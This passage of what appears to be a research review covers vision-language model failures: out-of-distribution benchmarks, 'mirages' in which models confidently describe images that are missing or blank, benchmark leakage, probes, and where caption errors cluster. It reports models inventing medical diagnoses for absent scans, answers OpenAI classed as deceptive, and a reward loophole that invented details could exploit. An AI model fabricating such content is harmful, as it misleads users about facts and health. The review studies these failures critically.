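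To rule out ordinary difficulty as the explanation, Lin and colleagues also built a comparison set from COCO objects that YOLOv8, an object detector, had trouble classifying. Only 206 of the 5,079 hard OODBench pairs (4.1%) were also in this set. Models that lost more accuracy on one set tended to lose less on the other. Gemini lost 6 points on the comparison set and 25 on OODBench, while LLaVA-NeXT lost 33 on the comparison set and 15 on OODBench. The correlation between the two losses was −0.65, but with only nine models it falls just short of conventional significance (p = 0.059).

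So the OODBench items are not simply objects that confuse a detector, though they may be difficult in another way. For example, a detector trained to find cups can easily find a clearly visible cup on a shelf behind a birthday party, but few people would mention the cup in a caption. A more direct test would compare flagged and unflagged objects of the same size and visibility.

Replacing the scoring models CLIP and BLIP-2 with GroupViT and LiT changed the accuracy of four tested models by no more than 2.2 points, so the result does not depend on anything specific to CLIP. The number of scorers mattered more. Accuracy was highest when one scorer selected the items, lowest with two, and mostly rose again with three. Lin and colleagues chose two, partly because they took the low accuracy to mean that the items were closest to truly OOD data. Because they used low accuracy to help choose the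 set, it is not independent evidence that the set is unfamiliar.

The safest reading of OODBench is that these models often overlooked objects that captions rarely mention. This is a serious weakness whatever its cause, but the 20-to-30-point drop in accuracy does not reliably isolate the effect of unfamiliarity.

### Shifts of known size

Oh and colleagues avoid the selection problem by starting from images close to a model's instruction-tuning data and moving away in steps. They also propose a theory of how much a shift can reduce performance. The theory is based on mutual information, the average of PMI over all pairs, which here measures how closely answers depend on inputs.

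Mutual information alone would be misleading, because its scale varies between subjects. If it is 2.0 for everyday photographs and 1.0 for medical scans, the model is not necessarily half as good at reading scans. Good answers about scans may simply draw on a narrower vocabulary. Effective mutual information (EMI) corrects for this by subtracting the value for reference answers:

$$\text{EMI} = I(\text{input};\ \text{model's answer}) - I(\text{input};\ \text{reference answer})$$

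The cost of a shift is the EMI on familiar data P minus the EMI on unfamiliar data Q. In the simplest case, where the right answer to a given input stays the same and images and questions go together in the same way, this cost is at most

$$\hat{H}\left(\sqrt{D(P_{\text{image}}, Q_{\text{image}})} + \sqrt{D(P_{\text{text}}, Q_{\text{text}})}\right) + 8\Delta^{1/4}$$

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to log 2 for distributions with no overlap. Ĥ is the largest combined uncertainty of the reference answer and the model's answer for any input. Δ is an upper bound on the difference between the overall mix of the model's answers and the mix of reference answers on the two datasets. The formula allows a larger loss when the images, questions or both differ more from the familiar data. A more general version adds terms for changes in how images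 and questions are paired and in which answers are right.

The bound is too loose to predict the size of a loss. Because of the fourth root, a Δ of only 0.0001 adds 0.8 to the bound, which is a lot when mutual information may be 1 or 2. The bound's usefulness depends on whether it ranks shifts correctly.

Oh and colleagues tested this with four LLaVA models. They started from COCO photographs with English questions and created 61 kinds of shift:

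- 34 artificial shifts, which combined blur or frost effects on the image with typing errors or replaced words in the question.
- 27 natural shifts, which combined more varied photographs, sorted by their distance from the COCO images, with translations of the questions into six languages.

A GPT-4 judge compared each of the model's answers with a reference answer, and the win rate was the share of comparisons the model won. Win rates generally fell as the shift grew, and changing the image and question together lowered them more than changing only one. EMI tracked the win rate fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.65 to 0.79 for artificial shifts and 0.46 to 0.72 for natural ones. The measured drop in EMI had a correlation with its theoretical limit of 0.75 for artificial shifts and 0.57 for natural ones, so the limit accounts for roughly a third of the variation in the drop under natural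 shifts.

The artificial shifts start from the same photographs, so differences in the objects shown cannot explain the decline. However, blur removes detail as well as making an image less familiar, so some questions may no longer have been answerable from the picture. The natural photographs avoid this problem, but their questions may be harder. EMI measures only how relevant the answers are to the inputs, as Oh and colleagues acknowledge. It cannot show whether a worse answer contained a spurious addition, was generic filler or was a refusal.

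### Newer models

The models in both studies are now old. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent benchmark of 544 elementary questions, some with images and some without. Models must, for example, count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, or name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, wrote new questions and kept those that at least one of five models had answered wrongly at least once in four tries. They then arranged the benchmark in families of four closely related questions.

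The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to answer consistently across repeated tries and every variant in a family of questions. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this stricter measure, at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

Some of this fall occurs because a model must give many correct answers to pass a family. If a family has four questions and each must be answered correctly four times, a model with an independent 3% chance of error on each of the 16 answers would pass only 61% of families. The actual pass rate is much higher, so the errors must be concentrated in certain families. Each of the top five models could solve at least some version of every task, which suggests that they have the necessary skills but apply them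 unreliably.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across all the models. Extra reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text and symbols. This fits the mixed results of step-by-step prompting on OODBench, since a model that misreads an image then reasons from the wrong facts.

Models scored much lower on other recent tests of seemingly easy vision tasks. *HumanSightBench* (2026) has 2,876 short-answer questions that people find easy. With three tries per question, the best of eight models solved 65.6% of them, and only 27.5% of those about counting. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tests careful scanning, such as counting tangled loops or separate regions. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of its 85 items and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, while three people averaged 96.1%. The best model's score on these easy-for-people tests depends heavily on the task,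 ranging from 11% on *An Exam for Active Observers* to 98% on a benchmark that mixes text and images.

These benchmarks consist of tasks that people find easy, whether or not training covered them. They lack a matched set of familiar images, so their error rates don't measure how much accuracy a current model loses on OOD images. They do show that perception remains a weak point, even where models rarely fail on a single try.

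In OODBench, Lin and colleagues treat a decline shared by all models as a sign of OOD data, and they expect ordinary difficulty to affect some models much more than others. But models can also share weaknesses in perception. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, classified 8,573 failures by 24 models and found that 66% of the failures on still images were errors of perception, such as misreading which way something faced or mistaking one object for another. On tasks that at least five models failed, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason. A shared decline may therefore reflect a shared weakness in perception as much as a gap in the models' training data.

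## What do models say when the image is missing or unreadable?

When a model gets a cluttered street scene wrong, the cause may be an unfamiliar object, poor perception or an awkward question. If researchers remove the image, every visual detail in the answer must come from the question and from what the model learned in training, so they can observe the language prior on its own. Images also go missing in ordinary use, for instance when a program drops an attachment before passing the question on.

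### Questions sent without their images

Asadi and colleagues built Phantom-0 to test for mirages, their term for answers about a non-existent image. It has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories that include chest X-rays, bird photographs, circuit diagrams and handwriting. One asks what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray". The models received the questions as plain text, with no image and no instruction about what to do without one. GPT-5 judged the responses. The mirage rate is the share of responses in which GPT-5 found no mention of a missing image and no expression of uncertainty.

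The models tested included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average they gave confident descriptions more than 60% of the time. In a second run, the prompt included a common evaluation instruction, "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data," and the rate for most models rose to between 90% and 100%.

The answers were often very specific. Gemini-3-Pro reported a Texas number plate, "BYR 3342", and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide that was not provided, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each with suitable anatomical detail. These answers are unrelated content.

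The judge received only the response and checked it for admissions, not invented details. It could therefore count a refusal to diagnose for safety reasons as a mirage if the response didn't mention the image, or clear a wholly invented description because it contained one "probably". These errors are unlikely to explain the high overall rate, since so many of the published examples are plain inventions, but small differences between models deserve little weight.

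### Invented diagnoses

To see what the mirages contained, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image: a skin mole, a heart trace (ECG), a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. They repeated each request 200 times. They attached no image, but wrote in the prompt that there was one attachment.

"Normal" and responses that gave no diagnosis were among the most frequent answers, but diseases taken together outnumbered both. The most common diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Someone whose photograph of a mole failed to upload could therefore receive a cancer diagnosis.

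This bias towards disease comes from one model and one prompt template, which asks for a "final diagnosis". People usually have moles photographed or tissue examined because they suspect something is wrong, so the images that accompany such requests probably show disease more often than a random sample would. The model may be reproducing that pattern. GPT-5 made the opposite error on a Phantom-0 question about a chest X-ray, reporting no acute abnormality. False reassurance about an X-ray that nobody has looked at could do as much harm as a false alarm.

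### How much of a score survives without images

Many benchmark questions contain hints about their answers, so a model can score well without the pictures. Asadi and colleagues express this as a mirage score:

$$\text{Mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%$$

Four leading models of the time each averaged a score of 70% to 80% across six benchmarks. Scores on individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

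Chance inflates these figures. GPT-5.1 got 76% of the four-option questions in MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level subjects, right with images. Random guessing would get 25% right, which is already a mirage score of 33%. One correction is to subtract the chance rate c from both accuracies:

$$\text{Corrected score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images} - c}{\text{accuracy with images} - c} \times 100\%$$

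The table applies this to GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro, on the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM and on MicroVQA, which has questions about microscope images.

| Benchmark | Chance | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Random guesser's mirage score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 25% | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 33% | 45% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 20% | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 31% | 52% |
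| MicroVQA | 20% | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 33% | 57% |

Correcting for random guessing also weakens a more striking claim by Asadi and colleagues, that for every model and benchmark tested, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 scored 47.9% without images and gained 28.1 points with them. Random guessing would score 25%, which leaves 22.9 points, fewer than the images added. On the other two benchmarks in the table, the claim still holds after the correction.

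Yes-or-no tests are affected most. The version of the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD used here has 430 such questions. If a model answered 75% of them correctly with images, guessing by coin toss without images would give a mirage score of 67%. This may partly explain why medical benchmarks looked so easy to answer without images.

Even the corrected scores are high, and a further experiment shows how well a model can answer from the text alone. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 question-and-answer pairs from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it outperformed every leading multimodal model tested and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%.

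The comparison favours the small model, because it was trained on the benchmark's own questions and the radiologists presumably had not practised on them. The model had learned how the question writers tend to phrase right and wrong options, which would be useless in a clinic. A high score on ReXVQA is therefore poor evidence that a model can read X-rays.

### Leaving the image out and telling the model to guess

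To find questions that can be answered without the image, benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this "guess mode" with omitting the image without telling the model. In guess mode, they told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked it to make its best guess and write down a reason.

GPT-5.1 scored lower in guess mode than with the silent omission on all three benchmarks in the table above. Across the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, it scored lower in guess mode in 23, higher in five and the same in two. A screening test that uses guess mode will therefore miss some questions that a model can answer without the image.

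The cause is less clear. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model told to guess reasons cautiously from the visible text, while a model that behaves as though it has an image also draws on hidden patterns in the dataset. In support, they report that Gemini-3-Pro was more accurate without images when the prompt named the benchmark, as if the model recognised the style of the questions.

More ordinary explanations are also possible. The guess prompt asks for a written reason and contradicts the other instructions, which still tell the model to answer from the image. A model may also put less effort into something described as a guess. Telling the model that the image is missing, without mentioning guessing or reasons, would help separate these explanations. The comparison covers only GPT-5.1, and Asadi and colleagues say their account of the mechanism is an inference.

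### What B-Clean removes

As a remedy for contaminated benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean. It works as follows:

1. Run every model to be compared on the whole benchmark without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training set and the removed questions, and remove whatever else it gets right.
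4. Compare the models, now with images, on the questions that are left.

They applied it, without the optional step, to GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro. It removed about three quarters of each benchmark.

A lucky guess is enough to remove a question, so the removals are weaker evidence against the benchmarks than they seem. With four options, a random guesser misses a question 75% of the time, and three independent guessers all miss it 0.75³ = 42% of the time, so they would remove 58% of the questions. With five options, they would remove 1 − 0.8³ = 49%. The last column below shows the share of questions the three models would be expected to remove, given their actual accuracies without images, if their successes were independent.

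| Benchmark | Options | Removed by B-Clean | Expected from three random guessers | Expected if the models' successes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 4 | 75.3% | 57.8% | 85.5% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 5 | 74.3% | 48.8% | 82.3% |
| MicroVQA | 5 | 77.0% | 48.8% | 79.0% |

B-Clean removed more questions than it would have if the models had guessed at random, so the text helps them answer. On MicroVQA, the number removed is close to the prediction in the last column. It would be far lower if the text of a fixed set of questions gave the answers away to every model, because the models would then succeed on the same questions. Whether a MicroVQA question was removed therefore depended largely on which models took part and how they happened to guess.

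The effect on scores is harder to interpret. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA, with images, fell from 61.5% on the full benchmark to 15.4% on the cleaned one, below the 20% expected from guessing. With only 240 questions left, a random guesser would score this low about once in 20 attempts, so the shortfall could be chance. But B-Clean also biases the scores downward, because it keeps only questions that every compared model got wrong without the image. On these questions, a model that ignored the images would score 0% if it always repeated its text-only answers and about 20% if it guessed again. GPT-5.1's score may reflect a mixture of repeated wrong answers, new guesses and some real use of the images.

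Cleaning a benchmark this way also increases the share of questions with mistakes in the answer key. A capable model seldom picks an option that is marked correct by mistake, so these questions tend to remain. If 3% of a benchmark's questions had wrong answers in the key and all of them were kept, they would make up 13% of a cleaned version that kept 23% of the original.

The order of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks, which Asadi and colleagues take as a sign that text cues had distorted the original rankings. But the new gaps are tiny. On the cleaned MMMU-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro overtook GPT-5.1 by 1.1 points, or about five questions out of 428. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures or comparing them with the scores of models that were not used in the cleaning. Running each model several times without images, and removing only the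 questions it answers correctly more often than chance, would discard fewer questions that a model got right by luck.

### Blank frames and wrong pictures

An image can also be present but useless. For example, a camera may send a black frame, or a clerk may attach another patient's scan. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models on such inputs in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*. They paired each of 1,000 questions with its correct image and with three bad ones: an all-black picture, a real image of the same general kind, and an image from a different field. The questions came from ten areas, including radiology, documents and video.

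Their LLM judge received a caption of what the model had been shown. It did not count a response as a mirage if the model acknowledged the problem or, when given an unrelated picture, described what that picture showed. By this more careful standard, the models as released still produced mirages for 45% to 88% of the bad inputs. These rates combine all three kinds of bad input, so the rates for black frames alone could differ.

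Wrong images of the right kind, such as a chest X-ray that doesn't match the question, are also the least certain cases. Two people who checked a sample of the test disagreed on 46 of 140 of them, compared with 13 of 140 black frames. Whether an X-ray matches a question can be a matter of judgement.

*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports similar rates of 57% to 75% for 14 models on 19,004 samples, which include unrelated, blank and noisy images. The two studies share several researchers, so their findings are not fully independent.

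Most damaged images are blurred or dark, rather than completely black or the wrong image, and may still contain part of the answer. A mirage rate doesn't apply to these images because the right response depends on what remains visible.

### Why ordinary training allows it

Ahmed and colleagues trace the failure to how these models learn. Training lowers a loss, which is the model's average surprise at the correct answer. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. A model that makes the best possible use of the question but ignores the image has a loss of H(A | Q), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the question is known. A model that also makes the best use of the image has a loss of H(A | Q, V). The penalty for never looking is the difference:

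$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

The penalty for ignoring the image equals the information the image adds to the question. For a yes-or-no question that the image settles completely, the penalty is one bit if the wording leaves both answers equally likely. The penalty falls to 0.47 bits if the wording already makes one answer 90% likely, and to 0.08 bits at 99%. A model therefore gains less from learning to use the image when the questions in its training data make their answers more predictable.

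Ordinary training data also pair every question with its proper image. The loss then doesn't depend at all on what the model would write without one, so nothing corrects a mirage. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model fills the gap as if it were averaging over the images that usually accompany such a question:

$$p(a \mid q, \varnothing) = \int p(a \mid q, v)\,\hat{p}(v \mid q)\,dv$$

∅ stands for the missing image, and p̂(v | q) is the probability of image v given question q, based on the training data. People often collect medical images because they show something noteworthy, so the average leans towards disease. This would explain Gemini-3-Pro's diagnoses and why they vary between runs. However, the averaging is an assumption, and a model trained on a lot of text about melanoma might give the same answers without it.

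Ahmed and colleagues' training experiments are more persuasive than their formula. They added black and wrong images to the training data, with target responses that point out the problem. Combined with an earlier training stage in which the models learned to match questions with their images, this cut the pooled mirage rate to between 3% and 18% and eliminated mirages on black frames. Training on generic refusals did not have the same effect. As a check, they also trained with an additional loss, derived from their theory, that rewards a model for using the correct image, but the mirage rate stayed close to its original level. The lack of training examples with black or wrong images therefore seems to matter more for mirages than the weak incentive to use the image. However, four training runs of one model declined between 3.5% and 25% of questions whose images were valid.

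### Signs inside the network

A model might also receive an image but answer from the text. The output alone won't reveal this, so Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of it in the models' internal activations. They used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict aspects of a model's behaviour from those activations.

To get labelled examples for a probe, Ben-Levi and colleagues ran each question with and without its image and compared the two responses. They labelled the response with the image "mirage-like" if both runs gave the same answer in similar words (a cosine similarity above 0.7 between their word counts). They labelled it "non-mirage-like" if the model responded, without the image, that it could not see one. They excluded other cases as too ambiguous.

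To keep the topic from revealing the label, they had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times, then looked for pairs about the same image in which only one wording led to a mirage-like response. The table shows how often probes trained on these pairs correctly predicted the label, using the main stream of activations and three benchmarks combined. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Classifier | Ovis2.5-2B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
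|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on one layer | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| Small neural network on one layer | 72.8% | 60.4% |
| Linear probe on all layers together | 64.0% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe on the difference between activations with and without the image | 91.8% | 77.4% |
| Baseline that reads only the words of the response | 64.9% | 52.2% |

The difference probe comes close to restating the label, so its score of 96% to 97% on VQA-RAD alone is less impressive than it looks. A response counts as mirage-like if it barely changes when the image is removed, and the probe measures how much the activations change under the same removal. The recorded activations appear to include those from the model's own response, so similar responses would produce similar activations anyway.

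The linear probe on one layer is a fairer test because it uses only the run with the image. It beats the baseline by 7 points for Ovis and 9 for Qwen, which is modest evidence that the activations contain information beyond the wording. The samples were small, with 164 paired examples for Ovis and 738 for Qwen.

The "mirage-like" label is also uncertain. A model that correctly finds pneumonia in an X-ray might also have guessed "pneumonia" without the image. If the two answers were worded similarly, its valid reading would be labelled "mirage-like". Ben-Levi and colleagues call the label a behavioural proxy and their findings correlational.

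They also propose that mirages come in two forms: the model either ignores the visual input and answers from textual bias, or answers from something like a false image that it forms internally. Their evidence is that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where the question's wording gives little help. They measured that help as the change in the log probability of the correct answer when the model reads the real question instead of "What is the answer?" For Ovis, the average change was +1.20 on MMMU-Pro, which makes the correct answer about 3.3 times as likely, and −0.41 on VQA-RAD, which makes it a third less likely.

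Training probes separately on questions that need the image and on questions that don't did not improve their accuracy, which stayed around 60%. An improvement would be expected if the two forms were distinct and easy to sort. Ben-Levi and colleagues respond that people and models may need the image for different questions, and they present the division as a hypothesis. If the division is real, it would affect the choice of remedies, because removing text cues from training data would not stop a model from forming a false image.

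### OpenAI's own test

OpenAI tested its own models on CharXiv, a benchmark about scientific charts, with all the images removed. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), o3 gave confident answers about the non-existent charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for the newer GPT-5.

The 9% seems hard to reconcile with Phantom-0, where GPT-5 was among the models that described missing images more than 60% of the time on average. Training probably explains part of the difference. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes tasks in which OpenAI deleted important content from a request, such as the image a user was asking about, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete the task. The CharXiv test closely resembles this training, so good results on it do not guarantee that the model will also admit when a bird photograph or a handwritten note is missing.

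The two tests also differ in the models they cover and the responses they count. The 9% figure is for the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, whereas Asadi and colleagues tested models both with and without extended reasoning. OpenAI counted responses that a classifier considered deceptive, while the Phantom-0 judge counted every response that neither admitted the image was missing nor expressed doubt. We can't tell how much each difference affects the results, but running GPT-5 on both sets of questions with the same judge would help.

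Later models did not keep the improvement. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) divides the CharXiv prompts by how strictly they prescribe the answer's format. On strict prompts, such as those requiring only an integer, the reasoning version of GPT-5.1 answered despite the missing image 34.3% of the time, and the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 did so 88.8% of the time. On lenient prompts, the rates were 34.1% and 54%.

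OpenAI explains that GPT-5.2 prioritized following the format over declining to answer. This is consistent with the large gap between its two rates, but it doesn't account for the whole increase from GPT-5.1, because GPT-5.2 answered 20 percentage points more often even under lenient rules. Over the same period, the share of responses in ordinary use that OpenAI classed as deceptive fell from 7.7% to 1.6%, so a model can evidently become more honest in general while getting worse at detecting a missing image. These rates may not apply to the several newer models OpenAI has since released.

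### Is it reasonable to assume that the image exists?

These failures could be blamed on the user, since writing "this chest X-ray" implies that there is one, and a cooperative listener normally accepts what a question presupposes. Some of the tests also mislead the model. The diagnosis experiment's prompt referred to an attachment that wasn't there. Asadi and colleagues also found that models detected missing images more often in ordinary chat applications than through developers' interfaces, but the line "Number of attachments: 1" largely removed the difference. The benchmark prompts required the model to select exactly one option, which left no room to report a problem.

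The objection has some force against those results, because a model told to pick a multiple-choice answer has to guess, and its guess should not be read as a claim to have seen something. The objection is much weaker against Phantom-0, where the model was free to write anything. Believing that an X-ray exists is no reason to describe a fracture in it. A response also doesn't count as a mirage if the model states its assumption, for example by explaining what such a scan would usually show.

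The objection also does not apply to black frames. The user did send an image, so the model's assumption was correct, and the image plainly contained no answer.

The strict formats are partly a design problem that developers can address. If a program accepts only an integer, a model cannot report a missing chart unless developers add a code for "no image". But a model may not use the code, as Lan and colleagues found with their "unknown" option, so the program should also check that a file has arrived.

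## Where do spurious additions and generic filler appear in an answer?

A model's description of an image it never received is entirely unreliable, but when it has a usable image, its errors are mixed with true statements, so readers need to know which sentences to distrust. Long captions are useful for studying where errors appear because they have enough sentences to compare the beginning with the end.

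*Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared different parts of captions written by six models. Statements that conflicted with a human description were most common in the middle, and vague text at the end.

### Labelling a caption by quarter

The study used 198 photographs for which people had written long, detailed descriptions. The models were Qwen-Plus, two sizes each of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, and the older LLaVA-1.5. The labelling works as follows:

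1. A language model splits the human description into short claims, such as "The steering wheel is black". A claim about a visual detail has a weight of 2, one about an action or relation 1.5, and one about an object or the general setting 1.
2. A second language model, the verifier, reads the caption being tested and marks each claim as supported, contradicted or missing. For the first two, it also quotes the relevant passage of the caption.
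3. A program splits the caption into sentences and divides them, in order, into four quarters.
4. A sentence counts as supported if the verifier quoted it for at least one supported claim, as contradicted if the verifier quoted it only for contradicted claims, and as generic if the verifier did not quote it at all.

One of the photographs shows an old arcade cabinet. The human description mentions a change machine, a kangaroo on the sign above the screen, a yellow car on a dirt track and a black steering wheel. Suppose a model wrote this six-sentence caption:

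| Quarter | Sentence | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | "An arcade cabinet stands beside a change machine." | Supported | The description mentions both. |
| First | "The sign above the screen shows a kangaroo and a dragon." | Supported | The kangaroo matches, and nothing counts the dragon. |
| Second | "The steering wheel is bright red." | Contradicted | The description gives its colour as black. |
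| Third | "On the screen, a yellow car drives along a dirt track." | Supported | The description mentions the car and the track. |
| Third | "A sticker gives the price as 75 cents." | Generic | The description leaves out the sticker. |
| Last | "The scene has a nostalgic charm." | Generic | The sentence matches no claim. |

Hu and colleagues calculate the shares for a quarter by giving each supported or contradicted sentence the total weight of its claims and each generic sentence a weight of 1. If the yellow colour has a weight of 2 and the driving 1.5, the third quarter is 78% supported (3.5 out of 4.5) and 22% generic.

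These labels only roughly match spurious additions and generic filler. A sentence may be contradicted because the model misread something real, such as the colour of a steering wheel. An invented detail isn't labelled "contradicted" if the human description doesn't mention its subject, as with the dragon that Qwen3-VL-4B actually reported. The generic label covers both filler and true details that the description omits. All three model captions published for this photograph mention the price sticker.

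### From the opening to the end

The table gives the average of the six models' results.

| Share of content | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 52.7% | 45.3% | 43.4% | 33.3% |
| Contradicted | 37.0% | 47.3% | 46.8% | 38.6% |
| Generic | 10.3% | 7.4% | 9.9% | 28.1% |

The share of contradicted content was about 10 percentage points higher in the middle two quarters of an answer than in the first. The increase ranged from 6.5 points for Qwen3-VL-8B to 21.6 for LLaVA-1.5 and was statistically clear for every model. Generic content rose by 9 to 38 points between the first and last quarters, and made up more than half of the last quarter of LLaVA-1.5's answers. It also rose in newer models on the same photographs, by 13.2 points for GPT-5.5 and 12.4 for Gemini-3.1-Pro.

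Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to what each part of a caption usually covers. The opening names the obvious objects, and the middle adds finer details, which are easier to get wrong. Near the end, descriptions of the atmosphere often replace concrete claims.

Contradictions drop at the end of a caption because more of the content there is generic, not because the models become more accurate. Excluding generic content, the contradicted share is 41% in the first quarter, 51% in the second, 52% in the third and 54% in the last. A specific detail near the end of a caption is therefore no more reliable than one in the middle.

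Volunteers compared samples of the labelled sentences with the photographs. Of 150 sentences labelled as contradicted, 139 conflicted with the image, three were correct where the human description was wrong, and eight were unclear. Of about 100 sentences labelled as generic from the ends of Qwen3-VL-4B's captions, 88% were filler, 8% gave correct details that the description had omitted, and 4% were wrong. The late rise is therefore mostly filler, at least for that model.

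Hu and colleagues ran the human descriptions through the same procedure and found them 93% supported in the first quarter and 95% in the last, with almost no contradictions. This is a weak control because the descriptions were checked against claims taken from those same descriptions, so a high score was almost guaranteed. Checking one person's description against claims from another's would show whether people also drift into filler.

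### Do other studies find the same pattern?

In *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2025) had people check more than 93,000 caption sentences from ten models against the images. Errors were least common in the first sentence, most common in the second to fourth, and less common again after the sixth. They suggest that late sentences are often closing remarks. The result supports the peak in the middle without relying on a reference description or an automatic judge. An automatic judge could have distorted the pattern, because they also found that vision-language models grading sentences one at a time gave early sentences higher scores whether or not they were correct.

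In HalDec-Bench, 15% of the sentences contained an error, far below the contradicted shares in the table above. The two studies used different models, images and labelling rules, so it is hard to tell what caused the gap. The quarter-by-quarter results are better evidence of where errors concentrate than of how common they are.

*From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) seems to contradict both studies. In 1,500 captions by LLaVA-1.5, the share of object mentions that were invented rose from 4.1% in the first claim to 6.8% in the second, 9.7% in the third and 17.9% from the fourth onwards. But a filler sentence that names no object does not affect this rate, and the results of Hu and colleagues also keep rising, on average, when filler is left out. The LLaVA-1.5 captions were also short, averaging 3.3 claims, so few would have had room for a long, vague ending.

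No study appears to have repeated the quarter-by-quarter analysis on out-of-distribution (OOD) images. Saito and colleagues come closest, finding that most of their models made more errors on illustrations and images containing text than on pictures of buildings and scenery, possibly because of what the training data covered. However, they report the effects of position and image type separately, so their results cannot show whether errors start earlier in captions of unusual images.

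Hu and colleagues used ordinary photographs. Captions of thermal images or medical scans may follow the same pattern, but this is an inference. Extending the pattern to sensor recordings, where models may add unsupported causes, is a larger inference. A model that recognises little in an image might run out of reliable things to write sooner, so filler or invented details could begin in the first few sentences.

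### Training against both failures

Hu and colleagues used their findings to design a training reward called PAGER (Position-Aware Grounded Evidence Reinforcement). They applied it to Qwen3-VL-4B with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes eight captions for an image, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to its original version. The reward has four terms:

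$$R = R_{\text{cov}} + R_{\text{mid}} + R_{\text{tail}} + R_{\text{len}}$$

**Coverage.** Let S be the total weight of the supported claims, C that of the contradicted claims and W that of all claims, including missing ones. Then

$$R_{\text{cov}} = \frac{S - 0.5\,C}{W}$$

**Detail in the middle.** M is the weight of supported claims about visual details, actions or relations that the caption mentions in its second or third quarter. These claims earn a bonus on top of the coverage reward:

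$$R_{\text{mid}} = 0.3\,\frac{M}{W}$$

**Filler at the end.** A language model decides whether each sentence in the last quarter is generic. If g is the generic share, the penalty is

$$R_{\text{tail}} = -0.2\,g$$

**Length.** A caption of L characters loses reward only if it exceeds a budget B of 512 characters plus 100 for each claim in the human description:

$$R_{\text{len}} = -0.05\,\log\big(1 + \max(0,\,L - B)\big)$$

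Hu and colleagues do not directly penalise omitted claims, so that the model is not forced to guess. With their weights, however, a guess can still raise the expected score even when it is probably wrong. If a guess about a listed claim has probability p of being right, it earns p − 0.5(1 − p) times the claim's weight on average, which is positive when p is above one third. The bonus for details in the middle lowers this threshold to 28%.

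The judge that detects filler also leaves a loophole at the end of the caption, because it checks only how specific a sentence is, not whether it is true. A caption could end with an invented detail, such as the cyclist having a flat tyre, and avoid the filler penalty. If the human description does not mention the tyres, the coverage term would not penalise the invention either.

Hu and colleagues tested a simpler reward that replaces the separate middle and end terms with a single weight, which is higher for details that come later in the caption. The table compares it with PAGER and with versions that lack one term. Every sentence counts equally in this table, so the figures differ from those in the earlier one.

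| Version | Rise in contradictions from opening to middle | Last quarter supported | Last quarter contradicted | Last quarter generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6 points | 29.0% | 29.8% | 41.2% |
| PAGER | 3.6 points | 43.6% | 23.5% | 32.9% |
| Single increasing weight | 3.7 points | 40.2% | 29.1% | 30.7% |
| PAGER without the middle term | 10.3 points | 41.8% | 24.1% | 34.1% |
| PAGER without the filler term | 3.9 points | 37.4% | 24.8% | 37.8% |

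The single weight produced slightly less filler than PAGER but 5.6 points more contradicted content in the last quarter. This reward encourages the model to be specific near the end, where it may have little left to report accurately, so errors replace some of the filler. In the last two rows, removing the middle term brought back the peak in contradictions, while removing the filler term mainly made the endings vaguer.

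PAGER reduced both contradictions and filler, but many errors remained. In the middle two quarters of the answer, the share of contradicted content fell from about 42% to 35%. The language model that supplied the training rewards also graded these results, though a second judge not used in training gave similar figures.

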